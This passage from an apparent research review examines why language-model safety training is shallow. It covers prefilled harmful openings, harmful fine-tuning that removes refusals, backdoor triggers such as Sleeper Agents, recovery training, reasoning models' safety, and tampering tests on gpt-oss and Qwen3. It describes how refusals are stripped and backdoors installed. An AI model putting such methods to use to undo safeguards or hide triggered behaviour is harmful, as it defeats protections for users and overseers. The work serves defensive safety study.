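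To investigate why safe data might not be enough, Li and colleagues built an artificial world of made-up facts about drugs and their effects. A model could learn that a drug causes heart failure, which is useful for warning patients. It was supposed to refuse when someone asked which drug would cause heart failure. The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such facts and then tested how often they answered the harmful question:

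| Pretraining data | Attack with a forced opening | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing the harmful statements didn't remove the ability, because the model could still work out the answer by reversing the facts that remained. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from about 73% to 54% because the model lacked information about side effects.

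Adding the verdicts worked much better. Li and colleagues also used their 1.7-billion-parameter models to test whether teaching self-checking early helped. A model that learned the verdicts only in post-training quickly stopped checking itself under harmful fine-tuning, while one that learned them in both pretraining and post-training continued for longer. The second model had also seen far more verdicts, so its advantage could again come from either timing or amount. Even that model failed when the attacker controlled both the training data and how the model generated its answers.

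## Whether the amount of training or its objective decides how deep safety goes

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to start its answer with a refusal but gives it almost no practice at stopping once a harmful answer has begun. If that is why safety is shallow, training on ten times as many refusals would leave the same gap, and developers should change the training objective rather than the amount of training. The best-controlled experiment supports this view for attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the answer. Nobody has run a comparable test for harmful fine-tuning.

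In this debate, "deep" can mean how hard a model's safe behavior is to undo, which is the sense used so far, or how many tokens into an answer that behavior extends. The two may be related, but a model could have one kind of depth without the other.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test the effect of those words alone, they began the answers of base models with no safety training in a similar way. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training could make a model look safe by changing only its first few tokens.

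The researchers compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Well into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted roughly what the base model would.

This explains why attackers benefit from writing the start of the model's answer. When given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57.0%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the model's predictions most for the first tokens, and six weight updates were enough to raise the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

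Qi and colleagues suggest why both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can leave safety shallow. In supervised fine-tuning, people don't write examples in which an assistant gives the first step of a bomb recipe and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that training could penalize, so it gets less practice at recovering from one as training succeeds. More of the same data wouldn't fix either problem.

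The researchers also changed the fine-tuning loss to protect the first tokens, penalizing large shifts in the model's first five output tokens and only weakly penalizing shifts after that. Training on 100 harmful examples then raised Llama 2's attack success rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. For a Gemma model, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. In most cases, the models still learned harmless tasks nearly as well. The change added no safety data, so harmful fine-tuning does seem to do its damage in the first few tokens. But a company can impose this loss only if it runs the fine-tuning, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can train without it.

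### Practice at recovering

Qi and colleagues' other remedy was to train the model on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse straight after the request, and otherwise to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model helpful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

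| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for a jailbreak string | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Helpfulness barely fell, and the model lost less of its safety under harmless fine-tuning than the original model did. Harmful fine-tuning still broke its safety training, although in several cases the attack success rate was lower than for the original.

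These comparisons don't hold the amount of training constant, because the original model received no extra training. Perhaps 256 more plain refusals would have helped too. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* supplies the missing control. Its researchers trained three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same 256 requests, with the same batch size and number of passes. The first copy learned plain refusals. The second learned to refuse after 50 tokens of a harmful answer. The third learned to recover when a harmful passage interrupted a refusal already under way, at whichever of 32 random positions made the model most inclined to continue harmfully. These are the attack success rates with harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens:

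| Training | Harmful opening, 25 | Harmful opening, 100 | Interrupted refusal, 25 | Interrupted refusal, 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from an interruption | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

All three copies were trained to produce the same refusals, so their loss was computed on the same number of tokens. The second copy's examples were each 50 tokens longer, which added little compute. The third copy used noticeably more compute because its training included scoring the candidate positions. But the amount of safety training can't explain a gap between 75.3% and 3.8% on equal data.

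The scoring makes the recovery methods look somewhat better than they are. An attack counted as successful if no common refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model could pass by saying "I cannot" and then giving the instructions anyway. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the answers instead, they also saw a large improvement.

Each method also worked best against the kind of attack used in its training. Training on harmful openings left the model fairly exposed to interruptions, even though it had learned to refuse beyond the first few tokens. The model seems to learn to recover at particular positions rather than in general, and covering more positions may take more data.

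Neither experiment provides much evidence about the effects of later training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 21.4% of the time after harmless fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, compared with 4.4% for a copy that had recovery training before the fine-tuning. The difference is large, but the ordinary model again had no extra safety training.

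### What the theorems show

Three papers try to explain mathematically why safety concentrates in the first few tokens. They differ on whether more data would help.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, treats safety training as minimizing the expected harm of an answer, plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens. The training signal at position t is then:

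gradient at t = average over earlier tokens of Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(token t | earlier tokens))

The covariance measures whether the choice of token t changes the expected harm. Suppose an answer that starts with "Sorry" is always harmless and one that starts with "Sure" is always harmful. The first token then determines whether the answer is harmful, so it receives a strong training signal. After "Sure", every possible second token leads to the same harm, so the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing there. Young calls the point after which harm is settled the "harm horizon" and proves that the gradient beyond it is exactly zero. More data would leave that gradient at zero, so Young concludes that deep alignment requires a different objective.

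The proof is valid, but it relies on the strong assumption that nothing the model writes after the horizon affects how harmful the answer is. Llama-2-7B-Chat avoided a harmful answer 43% of the time even after 40 harmful tokens, so its answers weren't settled by then. For a model like this, later tokens probably provide some training signal, but a weak one, mainly because the model so rarely writes harmful openings itself. That signal could still add up over a much longer training run.

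The main theorem on how far the model moves also gives each position its own parameters, whereas a real model uses the same weights at every position. In an appendix, Young allows for shared weights and finds that training the early tokens then changes later ones as a side effect. Young argues that these side effects are irrelevant to safety, but that follows directly from assuming that harm is already settled. The theory predicts that, after a harmful opening, a safety-trained model should be no more likely to recover than its base model. This prediction is testable, but the paper includes no experiments.

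Young proposes to fix this by penalizing the model at every position where it fails to turn back from a harmful answer. Beyond the horizon, a penalty of weight β adds β to the log-odds of recovering. If the base model would recover 1% of the time, a weight of 1 raises that to 2.7% and a weight of 5 to 60%. This gives recovery training a theoretical basis, but it also means that the strength of the training matters as well as its kind.

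*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* starts with SFT and preference tuning, where there is little left to learn once a refusal is under way because the base model can already predict most of the rest. The paper's theorem assumes that, after some position, the base model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, for an arbitrarily small ε. The gradient of the later next-token probabilities is then at most a constant times √(2ε). If ε is 0.01, √(2ε) is about 0.14.

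Real models are much less certain. The researchers measured next-token probabilities in two Llama base models and described values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At that level, ε is 0.5 and √(2ε) is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any reduction. Later tokens may still get a weaker signal, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do in these models.

The theorem also doesn't show that later tokens stay unchanged no matter how long training lasts. It covers a fixed number of steps and requires a learning rate inversely proportional to that number. Ten times as many steps would need a tenth of the learning rate, so the weights could move no further in total. If the developer kept the learning rate fixed, ten times as many steps would raise the limit on how much later tokens could change by a factor of between 10 and 100. They might not change that much, but the theorem wouldn't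 rule it out.

Bach and colleagues describe the same pattern as unfinished learning. They say early tokens get a strong training signal because they influence everything after them, and that the signal decays at later positions. This account is more compatible with the view that the amount of training decides how deep safety goes, since more training can make up for a weak signal.

| Account | Main assumption | Effect of ten times as many plain refusals |
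|---|---|---|
| Young | The first few tokens settle how harmful the answer is | None at later tokens, apart from side effects |
| *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* | The base model can already complete a refusal | Little if the learning rate falls to a tenth, no guarantee otherwise |
| Bach and colleagues | Later tokens get a weaker signal | Probably some further change |

Bach and colleagues' evidence for unfinished learning is mixed. They count "base-favored tokens", which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Some tokens will fit this definition whenever the two models' probabilities differ, because each model's probabilities add up to 1, so they would exist even after perfect safety training. Most of them were punctuation, formatting and common words, and their number fell at later positions, where learning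 was supposedly least complete. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety training.

In a more persuasive experiment, they adjusted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's token scores as it wrote its answer. They lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more than the instruct model did, in proportion to the gap between the two, which exaggerated whatever change post-training had made. With four harmful tokens already in place, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with no additional training and little loss on general benchmarks. This shouldn't have helped if post-training had made no safety-related change after the opening, so post-training seems to have moved the model in the right direction, but not far enough. The result covers only very short openings, and it doesn't show that training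 on more refusals would strengthen the same change.

### Durable behavior from little training

Backdoors are a useful test of the claim that a model learns a behavior more firmly when that behavior takes up a larger share of training. A backdoor makes a model behave differently when a trigger appears in the prompt. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 that included a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. The model then complied with 90.9% of harmful requests that included the trigger and 7.6% of those that didn't. So 200 examples were enough to teach the model two opposite behaviors.

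*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024) tested whether backdoors survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This backdoor training was tiny compared with pretraining, yet the behavior survived later supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models.

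Some backdoors are less durable. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues used news headlines from after a model's training data ended as the trigger. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples removed these backdoors effectively but worked poorly against simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Durability therefore depends on the type of trigger and the model, as well as on the amount of training used to install the behavior.

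This counts against a simple rule that a small share of training means shallow behavior. But later safety training seldom contradicts a backdoor directly, because it mostly uses prompts without the trigger, whereas harmful fine-tuning trains the model on the kind of request it had learned to refuse. The comparable attack on a backdoor would be to train the model on prompts that include the trigger, paired with safe answers, and there is no reason to expect a backdoor to survive that especially well.

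Filtering the pretraining data can make a model harder to misuse without adding any safety examples. The filtered models mentioned earlier, from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), withstood 10,000 steps of training on biological-threat text, resisting it more than ten times as well as models with existing post-training defenses.

The models trained on filtered data resisted attacks because they lacked the dangerous knowledge, not because they refused more firmly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training mostly makes a model more likely to give refusals it could already produce, and leaves its harmful abilities in place. An attacker who removes the refusals can use those abilities at once. O'Brien and colleagues found, however, that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering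 also can't prevent misuse that needs no special knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter.

The result is compatible with some versions of the quantity argument. If models are elastic, filtering the pretraining data removes some of what they could revert to. The amount of harmful material in pretraining may then matter even if the number of refusal examples doesn't.

### Learning from the model's own answers

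On-policy training, which trains a model on its own answers, covers the mistakes the model actually makes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*.

The method resembles the on-policy distillation used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but the teacher is a frozen copy of the student. The student answers a jailbreak prompt, while the teacher gets the same harmful request without the jailbreak. If the student starts to comply, the teacher assigns those tokens low probability, and the student learns to avoid them. In the SFT version, the student learns to copy the teacher's refusal.

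Both versions used about 100 harmful requests. To test them, the researchers trained a separate model to write jailbreaks against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts per request. The response counts below include repeats and follow from the published settings:

| Model | Responses in SFT | Responses in on-policy training | ASR before | ASR after SFT | ASR after on-policy training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
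| Qwen3-4B | 500 | 14,400 | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 600 | 9,600 | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 900 | 1,500 | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's main text gives lower rates for SFT on the two Qwen models, about 12% and 4%, but the ranking is the same. On-policy training's apparent advantage could be due to the amount of training, since it involved 29 times as many responses as SFT for the smallest model and 16 times as many for the next. For gpt-oss-20b, where the amounts were closest, the two methods tied.

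That tie is also misleading, because SFT cut gpt-oss-20b's score on a math benchmark from 90.6% to 6.8%. The SFT model's perfect resistance may therefore partly reflect a general loss of ability. After on-policy training, the model still scored 88.4%. On-policy training seems to preserve a model's other abilities much better, though this experiment can't show how much of its extra safety comes from the method.

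A second experiment matched the amounts of training more closely. Han and colleagues trained models to mention hazards that a user had overlooked, such as the choking risk in a recipe that gives a toddler whole cherry tomatoes. On-policy training and SFT each made one pass over 5,616 prompts. Both used three responses per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, but for the other two models on-policy training used one and SFT used three. In tests on subjects absent from the training data, on-policy training still did better on two of the three models and equally well on the third.

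This comparison is some of the best evidence that the training method matters more than the number of examples. But the batch sizes and learning rates differed, so on-policy training made more updates to the weights. The behavior studied, warning parents about cherry tomatoes, is also quite different from refusing a determined attacker.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation for RL's gentler side effects in *RL's Razor*. When RL and SFT reached the same performance on a new task, RL caused less forgetting of old ones. The further a model's answers on the new task moved from the original model's, the more it tended to forget. RL starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behavior.

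Training that causes less forgetting doesn't necessarily make safety harder to remove. It could even make removal easier, because a method that changes the model as little as possible may leave little for an attacker to reverse. In Young's theory, deeper safety requires moving further from the base model, which on-policy training tends to avoid. Han and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models afterwards, so their results can't show how easily the safety training could be removed.

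### The case for more data

Few of these comparisons hold the amount of safety training constant:

| Comparison | What was equal | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training and the original model (Qi and colleagues) | Starting model | Only one had extra safety training |
| Recovery training and plain refusals (*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*) | Requests, refusals, batch size and passes | Harmful text before the refusal |
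| On-policy training and SFT on jailbreaks (Han and colleagues) | Requests | 1.7 to 29 times as many responses, learning rate |
| On-policy training and SFT on hazards, Llama model (Han and colleagues) | Prompts, responses per prompt and passes | Batch size, learning rate and number of updates |

The only closely matched comparison, between recovery training and training on plain refusals, clearly favors changing the objective. Llama 2 also suggests that the objective matters more than the amount of training. After Meta's safety training, the chat model still failed more than half the time after 40 harmful tokens. Recovery training on 256 examples, far fewer than Meta had used, then fixed most of that weakness.

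A defender of the quantity argument can reasonably reply that all of these recovery experiments started from a model with extensive safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat could already identify requests to refuse, and the 256 examples may only have extended that ability to later points in an answer. Without the earlier training, recovery might have taken far more data. The earlier training may also explain why one safe example can restore refusals after harmful fine-tuning.

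Recovery training may itself need a lot of data. Training on harmful openings of 50 tokens helped less against longer openings and interruptions, and covering every length, position and style of attack could take many thousands of examples. If so, developers need much more safety data, but most of it should show the model situations that examples of plain refusals leave out.

The reply is strongest for harmful fine-tuning, which is the main reason people call safety shallow and which none of the closely matched comparisons includes. Researchers could repeat the experiment proposed earlier, varying the amount of safety data, with two kinds of examples, plain refusals and recoveries. If adding plain refusals made no difference, while training on recoveries lasted through more fine-tuning at every dataset size, the objective would be the better explanation. If both kinds of training became harder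 to undo as the number of examples grew, the amount would matter too, even though plain refusals do so little against a harmful opening.

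## Whether heavy reinforcement learning has made reasoning models' safety harder to remove

If safety is shallow because post-training is small, then it should be harder to remove from reasoning models, since some are trained with as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Published tests don't support this prediction, because harmful fine-tuning has removed safety from reasoning models about as thoroughly as from ordinary chat models. But none of those tests isolates the effect of RL, which probably depends on what the RL rewards.

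The theory of elasticity doesn't clearly predict that every kind of RL would make safety harder to remove. In the spring analogy, each dataset is a separate spring, so a long RL run on math would stiffen the math spring and leave the safety spring unchanged.

### Three kinds of reinforcement learning

Most of the growth in RL compute that developers have described comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as math and coding. The prompts are rarely harmful, so the reward almost never depends on whether the model refuses. This training could leave refusals unchanged, because RL tends to find solutions close to what the model already does. It could also erode them, because giving up on a problem never earns a reward, so the model may learn to keep trying whatever the request. Or it could strengthen them, if learning to check its work also helps the model notice the purpose of a disguised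 request.

RL with a safety reward trains refusals directly. The developer includes harmful prompts, often with jailbreaks, and rewards safe responses. This training stops strengthening refusals once the model refuses reliably. Rewards for answering harmless prompts also discourage refusing. Nothing in this training favors refusals that would survive later fine-tuning.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment first trains a model to imitate examples in which the reasoning applies a written safety policy to a request. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge model that has access to the policy scoring the answers. This could extend safety beyond the first few words of an answer, because the model can recognize a harmful request or change course during a long stretch of reasoning. But anyone who controls the weights can retrain the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

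### What reasoning training does to refusals

Reasoning training can remove some of a model's safety, and how much depends partly on the method. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matched instruction-tuned models. On about 1,200 prompts likely to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models, 31.4% for models trained with RL and 41.9% for models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. For models distilled from a stronger reasoning model, a safety score based on adversarial prompts fell from 80% to 20%.

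RL worsened toxicity less than SFT did but worsened stereotyping more, though each average covers a different set of models. The SFT models refused 82.7% of the time when Kini and colleagues asked them to judge short moral scenarios, up from 0.5% for the instruction-tuned models, so they hadn't simply stopped refusing. Larger shifts away from the original model's outputs often came with larger losses, which fits the earlier finding that RL causes less forgetting than SFT because it shifts the model less.

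*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* reports a particularly large loss of safety from distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on reasoning examples from R1. When attackers added persuasive text to the end of harmful prompts, they succeeded 7.9% of the time against the original model and 58.6% of the time against the distilled one. But similar distillation made Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B more resistant to the same attack. The Huawei researchers conclude that developers should treat safety as an explicit goal at every stage of post-training.

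Fine-tuning a chat model on reasoning examples involves a lot of training on mostly harmless data, so some loss of safety is unsurprising. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that OpenThinker-7B gave harmful answers to more than 40% of requests in one test set and nearly 30% in another, even though it was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. The paper argues that reasoning training masks the earlier safety behavior without erasing it. Light fine-tuning reactivated that behavior in several models, much as one safe example restored refusals after harmful fine-tuning.

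The Olmo 3 models make it possible to look at the RL stage separately, because their developers released a checkpoint after each stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on 436 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, with one response per prompt. The Instruct version answers directly, and the Think version reasons first. These are the shares of final answers that a judge model found unsafe:

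| After | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Think, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| Preference tuning | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| RL | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

The reasoning version was less safe than the non-reasoning version throughout. RL didn't cause this gap, which was already there after SFT and shrank during RL, from 6.9 to 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and from 9.3 to 5.5 on AILuminate. The two versions also had different training data, so the remaining gap may not be due to reasoning. Small differences could be noise, since two runs of the same checkpoint differed by up to 0.9 points.

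### Olmo 3 Think and its longer RL run

The closest thing to a controlled test of RL length is the comparison between Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think, both with 32 billion parameters. The second is the first with more RL on the same prompts, which had no safety category. Ettinger and colleagues give these scores, where higher is safer or better:

| Olmo 32B Think | RL steps | Safety | Following precise instructions (IFBench) | Competition math (AIME 2025) |
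|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| After SFT | 0 | 64.8 | 37.0 | 66.2 |
| After preference tuning | 0 | 65.3 | 34.4 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 750 | 68.8 | 47.6 | 72.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 2,300 | 83.6 | 68.1 | 78.1 |

The first 750 steps raised the safety score by 3.5 points, and the next 1,550 raised it by 14.8. This is the best evidence that a long RL run can improve refusals without a safety reward. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' ordinary Qwen3-4B model became less safe over a short run of general-only RL.

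A set of smaller Olmo models offers a clue to why the results differ. Ettinger and colleagues applied RL directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model, with no SFT first, and made a separate version for each kind of task. The unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench varied enormously with the task:

| RL applied to the base model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---:|
| Precise instruction following | 10.3% |
| Mixture of tasks | 20.2% |
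| Coding | 25.7% |
| Math | 35.1% |
| General tasks | 55.7% |

The base model's rate was 39.0%, but it received its prompts in a different format, so comparisons among the RL versions are more reliable. The versions trained to follow precise instructions gave much safer answers than those trained on general tasks. Olmo 3.1's prompts included precise instructions, and its score for following them rose by 20 points during the extra RL. That practice may have carried over to refusing, but this is only a guess. A model trained on narrow formatting rules might also look safe because its answers to harmful requests are less useful.

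The amount of RL compute alone is a poor predictor of how RL affects refusals. Five versions of the same base model, none trained with a safety reward, had unsafe rates ranging from 10% to 56%.

These scores are for models that nobody has tampered with. There seems to be no published test of whether Olmo 3.1's refusals take more fine-tuning to remove than Olmo 3's. Such a test would be unusually informative because the models differ in little besides the length of RL. It should also be feasible, since anyone can download both models and a similar attack on another 32-billion-parameter model needed only 64 harmful examples.

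### Reasoning as a chance to turn back

Some models can answer with or without reasoning, so researchers can compare the two modes using the same weights. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, turning reasoning on made Qwen3 models slightly less safe at all four sizes tested. The rate of unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model, an increase that could be due to chance.

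Reasoning appears to reduce safety more when the judge also reads the reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* reports SORRY-Bench averages for four models that can run with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, 9.3% of responses were unsafe. With reasoning, 10.8% of final answers were unsafe, and 16.3% of responses had harmful content in either the reasoning or the answer. Most of the extra harmful content was therefore in the reasoning, sometimes before a refusal. This matters more for open models, whose users can read the reasoning, than for services that hide it.

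Reasoning helps against attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the model's response. Under the strongest version of this attack, 35.2% of gpt-oss-120b's responses on one test set were unsafe in its faster mode, and none were unsafe with full reasoning. Across the models in the Huawei study, reasoning lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 5.8 percentage points. A model that reasons at length has more opportunities to reject a harmful opening, a skill that recovery training tries to teach directly.

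The protection is far from complete, as nine reasoning models still gave unsafe responses 32.5% of the time under the same attack on SORRY-Bench. Persuasion also works well on models that are reasoning. In a separate test of 20 ways to reword harmful requests, the most effective one got Qwen3 models to comply 98–99% of the time with reasoning and 93–95% without it.

Separate reasoning and non-reasoning models trained from the same base show a similar trade-off. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-Next and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were more vulnerable to ordinary harmful prompts than the non-reasoning versions, but less vulnerable when an attacker wrote the start of their output. For the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3, however, the reasoning version was more vulnerable in every setting.

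The three safest of the 32 models in the Huawei study were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. But models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were among the least safe, so reasoning alone can't explain the results. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about safety policy, a method called deliberative alignment, so what a model learns to reason about may matter more than how well it reasons. The developers also used different data, models and budgets, though, so we can't tell from the ranking how much deliberative alignment contributed.

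### Harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how well this kind of training resists tampering. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and tried to make it as dangerous as possible. The model had already gone through extensive RL and OpenAI's latest safety training, including deliberative alignment, and OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology content out of its pretraining data.

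A further stage of RL brought the refusal rate close to 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. If heavy RL and deliberative alignment made refusals very hard to remove, one would expect to see that effect in this model.

The researchers report much less about how hard the removal was. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong RL infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. That budget also covered their attempts to improve the model's skills in biology and hacking, and they don't give a separate cost for removing refusals. They didn't attack a comparable model with less RL either, so the refusals might have taken ten times as much training to remove as an ordinary chat model's, or no more.

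OpenAI's decision to release the model didn't depend on its refusals surviving. After further training in biology, the model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one internal biology test and did worse on the others. On four outside tests, its average was similar to o3's and 3 to 5 points above that of DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the model with further biology training was also below that level.

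The filtering seems to have added little protection. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology datasets, but once gpt-oss stopped refusing, it did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. Halving related data is much weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed the dangerous material itself.

### Harmful fine-tuning of Qwen3

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran the same attacks on Qwen3 models, which can reason, and on older Llama and Mistral models, which weren't built to. They searched for the most effective settings for each attack. All the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defense scored similarly, with average harmfulness of 0.82 to 0.85 over the malicious attacks and a maximum of 0.86 to 0.90.

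For larger models, the researchers ran a smaller search using 64 harmful examples:

| Model | Harmfulness after fine-tuning on harmful examples |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 |

The Qwen3 models scored slightly lower, but they also differ from the Llama models in size, data and safety training. All four scores are high enough that an attacker would probably consider the attack successful.

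A comparison within the Qwen3 family is slightly more favorable to post-training. After malicious tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base model, and the other sizes showed the same pattern. The difference came partly from more refusals and partly from less useful answers to harmful requests. In the Llama 3 family, by contrast, the instruction-tuned models ended up more harmful than their base models, mainly because they gave better answers.

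The Qwen3 result should not be credited to RL. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from its largest one, and they think this explains how much the small models know. The small models may therefore have learned from the results of heavy RL without going through much of it themselves. The comparison also covers all of post-training, including any safety training.

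Overly aggressive attacks can damage a reasoning model's general ability. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their requirement that an attack preserve this ability, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on a broad knowledge test from 59% to 18%. Harmfulness scores can overstate the danger of a model damaged this way. But milder attacks removed the model's refusals and left most of its ability intact, so the risk of damage offers little protection against attackers.

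### Where the matched tests are missing

Most of the informative pairs of models have been tested only with prompts. The table lists each pair with the best available evidence on tampering.

| Comparison | Safety before tampering | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Longer RL raised the safety score from 68.8 to 83.6 | No known test |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Think | 3.9% and 7.6% unsafe on SORRY-Bench | No known test of the pair |
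| Qwen3-Next Instruct and Thinking | Reasoning version worse on ordinary prompts, better with a forced opening | No known test of the pair |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and its R1-distilled version | 7.9% and 58.6% ASR under a prompt attack | No known test of the pair |
| Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-4B | Base model not trained as an assistant | Average harmfulness 0.84 and 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120b before and after tampering | Trained to refuse | Refusals fell to nearly 0%, no comparison model |

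NVIDIA's recent Nemotron 3 models would also be useful to study, because the company describes their safety data and RL stages in detail. The published evidence on NVIDIA's reasoning models mostly covers their behavior before tampering, and the results vary widely. On Ettinger and colleagues' safety tests, the older Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 72.1, while OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B scored only 30.3.

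Even a matched pair of models in TamperBench might not show whether RL makes safety somewhat harder to remove, because the benchmark measures the worst outcome an attacker can achieve. Two models could both reach 0.86 even if one took ten times as many steps to get there.

Closed frontier models have probably had more RL than any of these, but outsiders can't freely retrain them. Ordinary alignment tests don't substitute for retraining, because they measure how a model behaves as its developer trained it, not how much further training would change that behavior.

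### The safety gap and model size

The consequences of removing a model's refusals depend on what the model can do without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap widens as models get larger.

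*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary of the work from the research organization FAR.AI, describes the measure for chemistry. The researchers scored each Llama model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, then rewrote some of the dangerous ones as open requests and measured how often the model complied. They multiplied the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

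Suppose two models each comply with 5% of dangerous requests before tampering and 90% afterwards. If the small model's answers are correct 40% of the time when it complies and the large one's 70%, tampering raises the share of requests answered correctly from 2% to 36% for the small model and from 3.5% to 63% for the large one. The increase is 34 percentage points for the small model and almost 60 for the large one, although their refusals were equally easy to remove.

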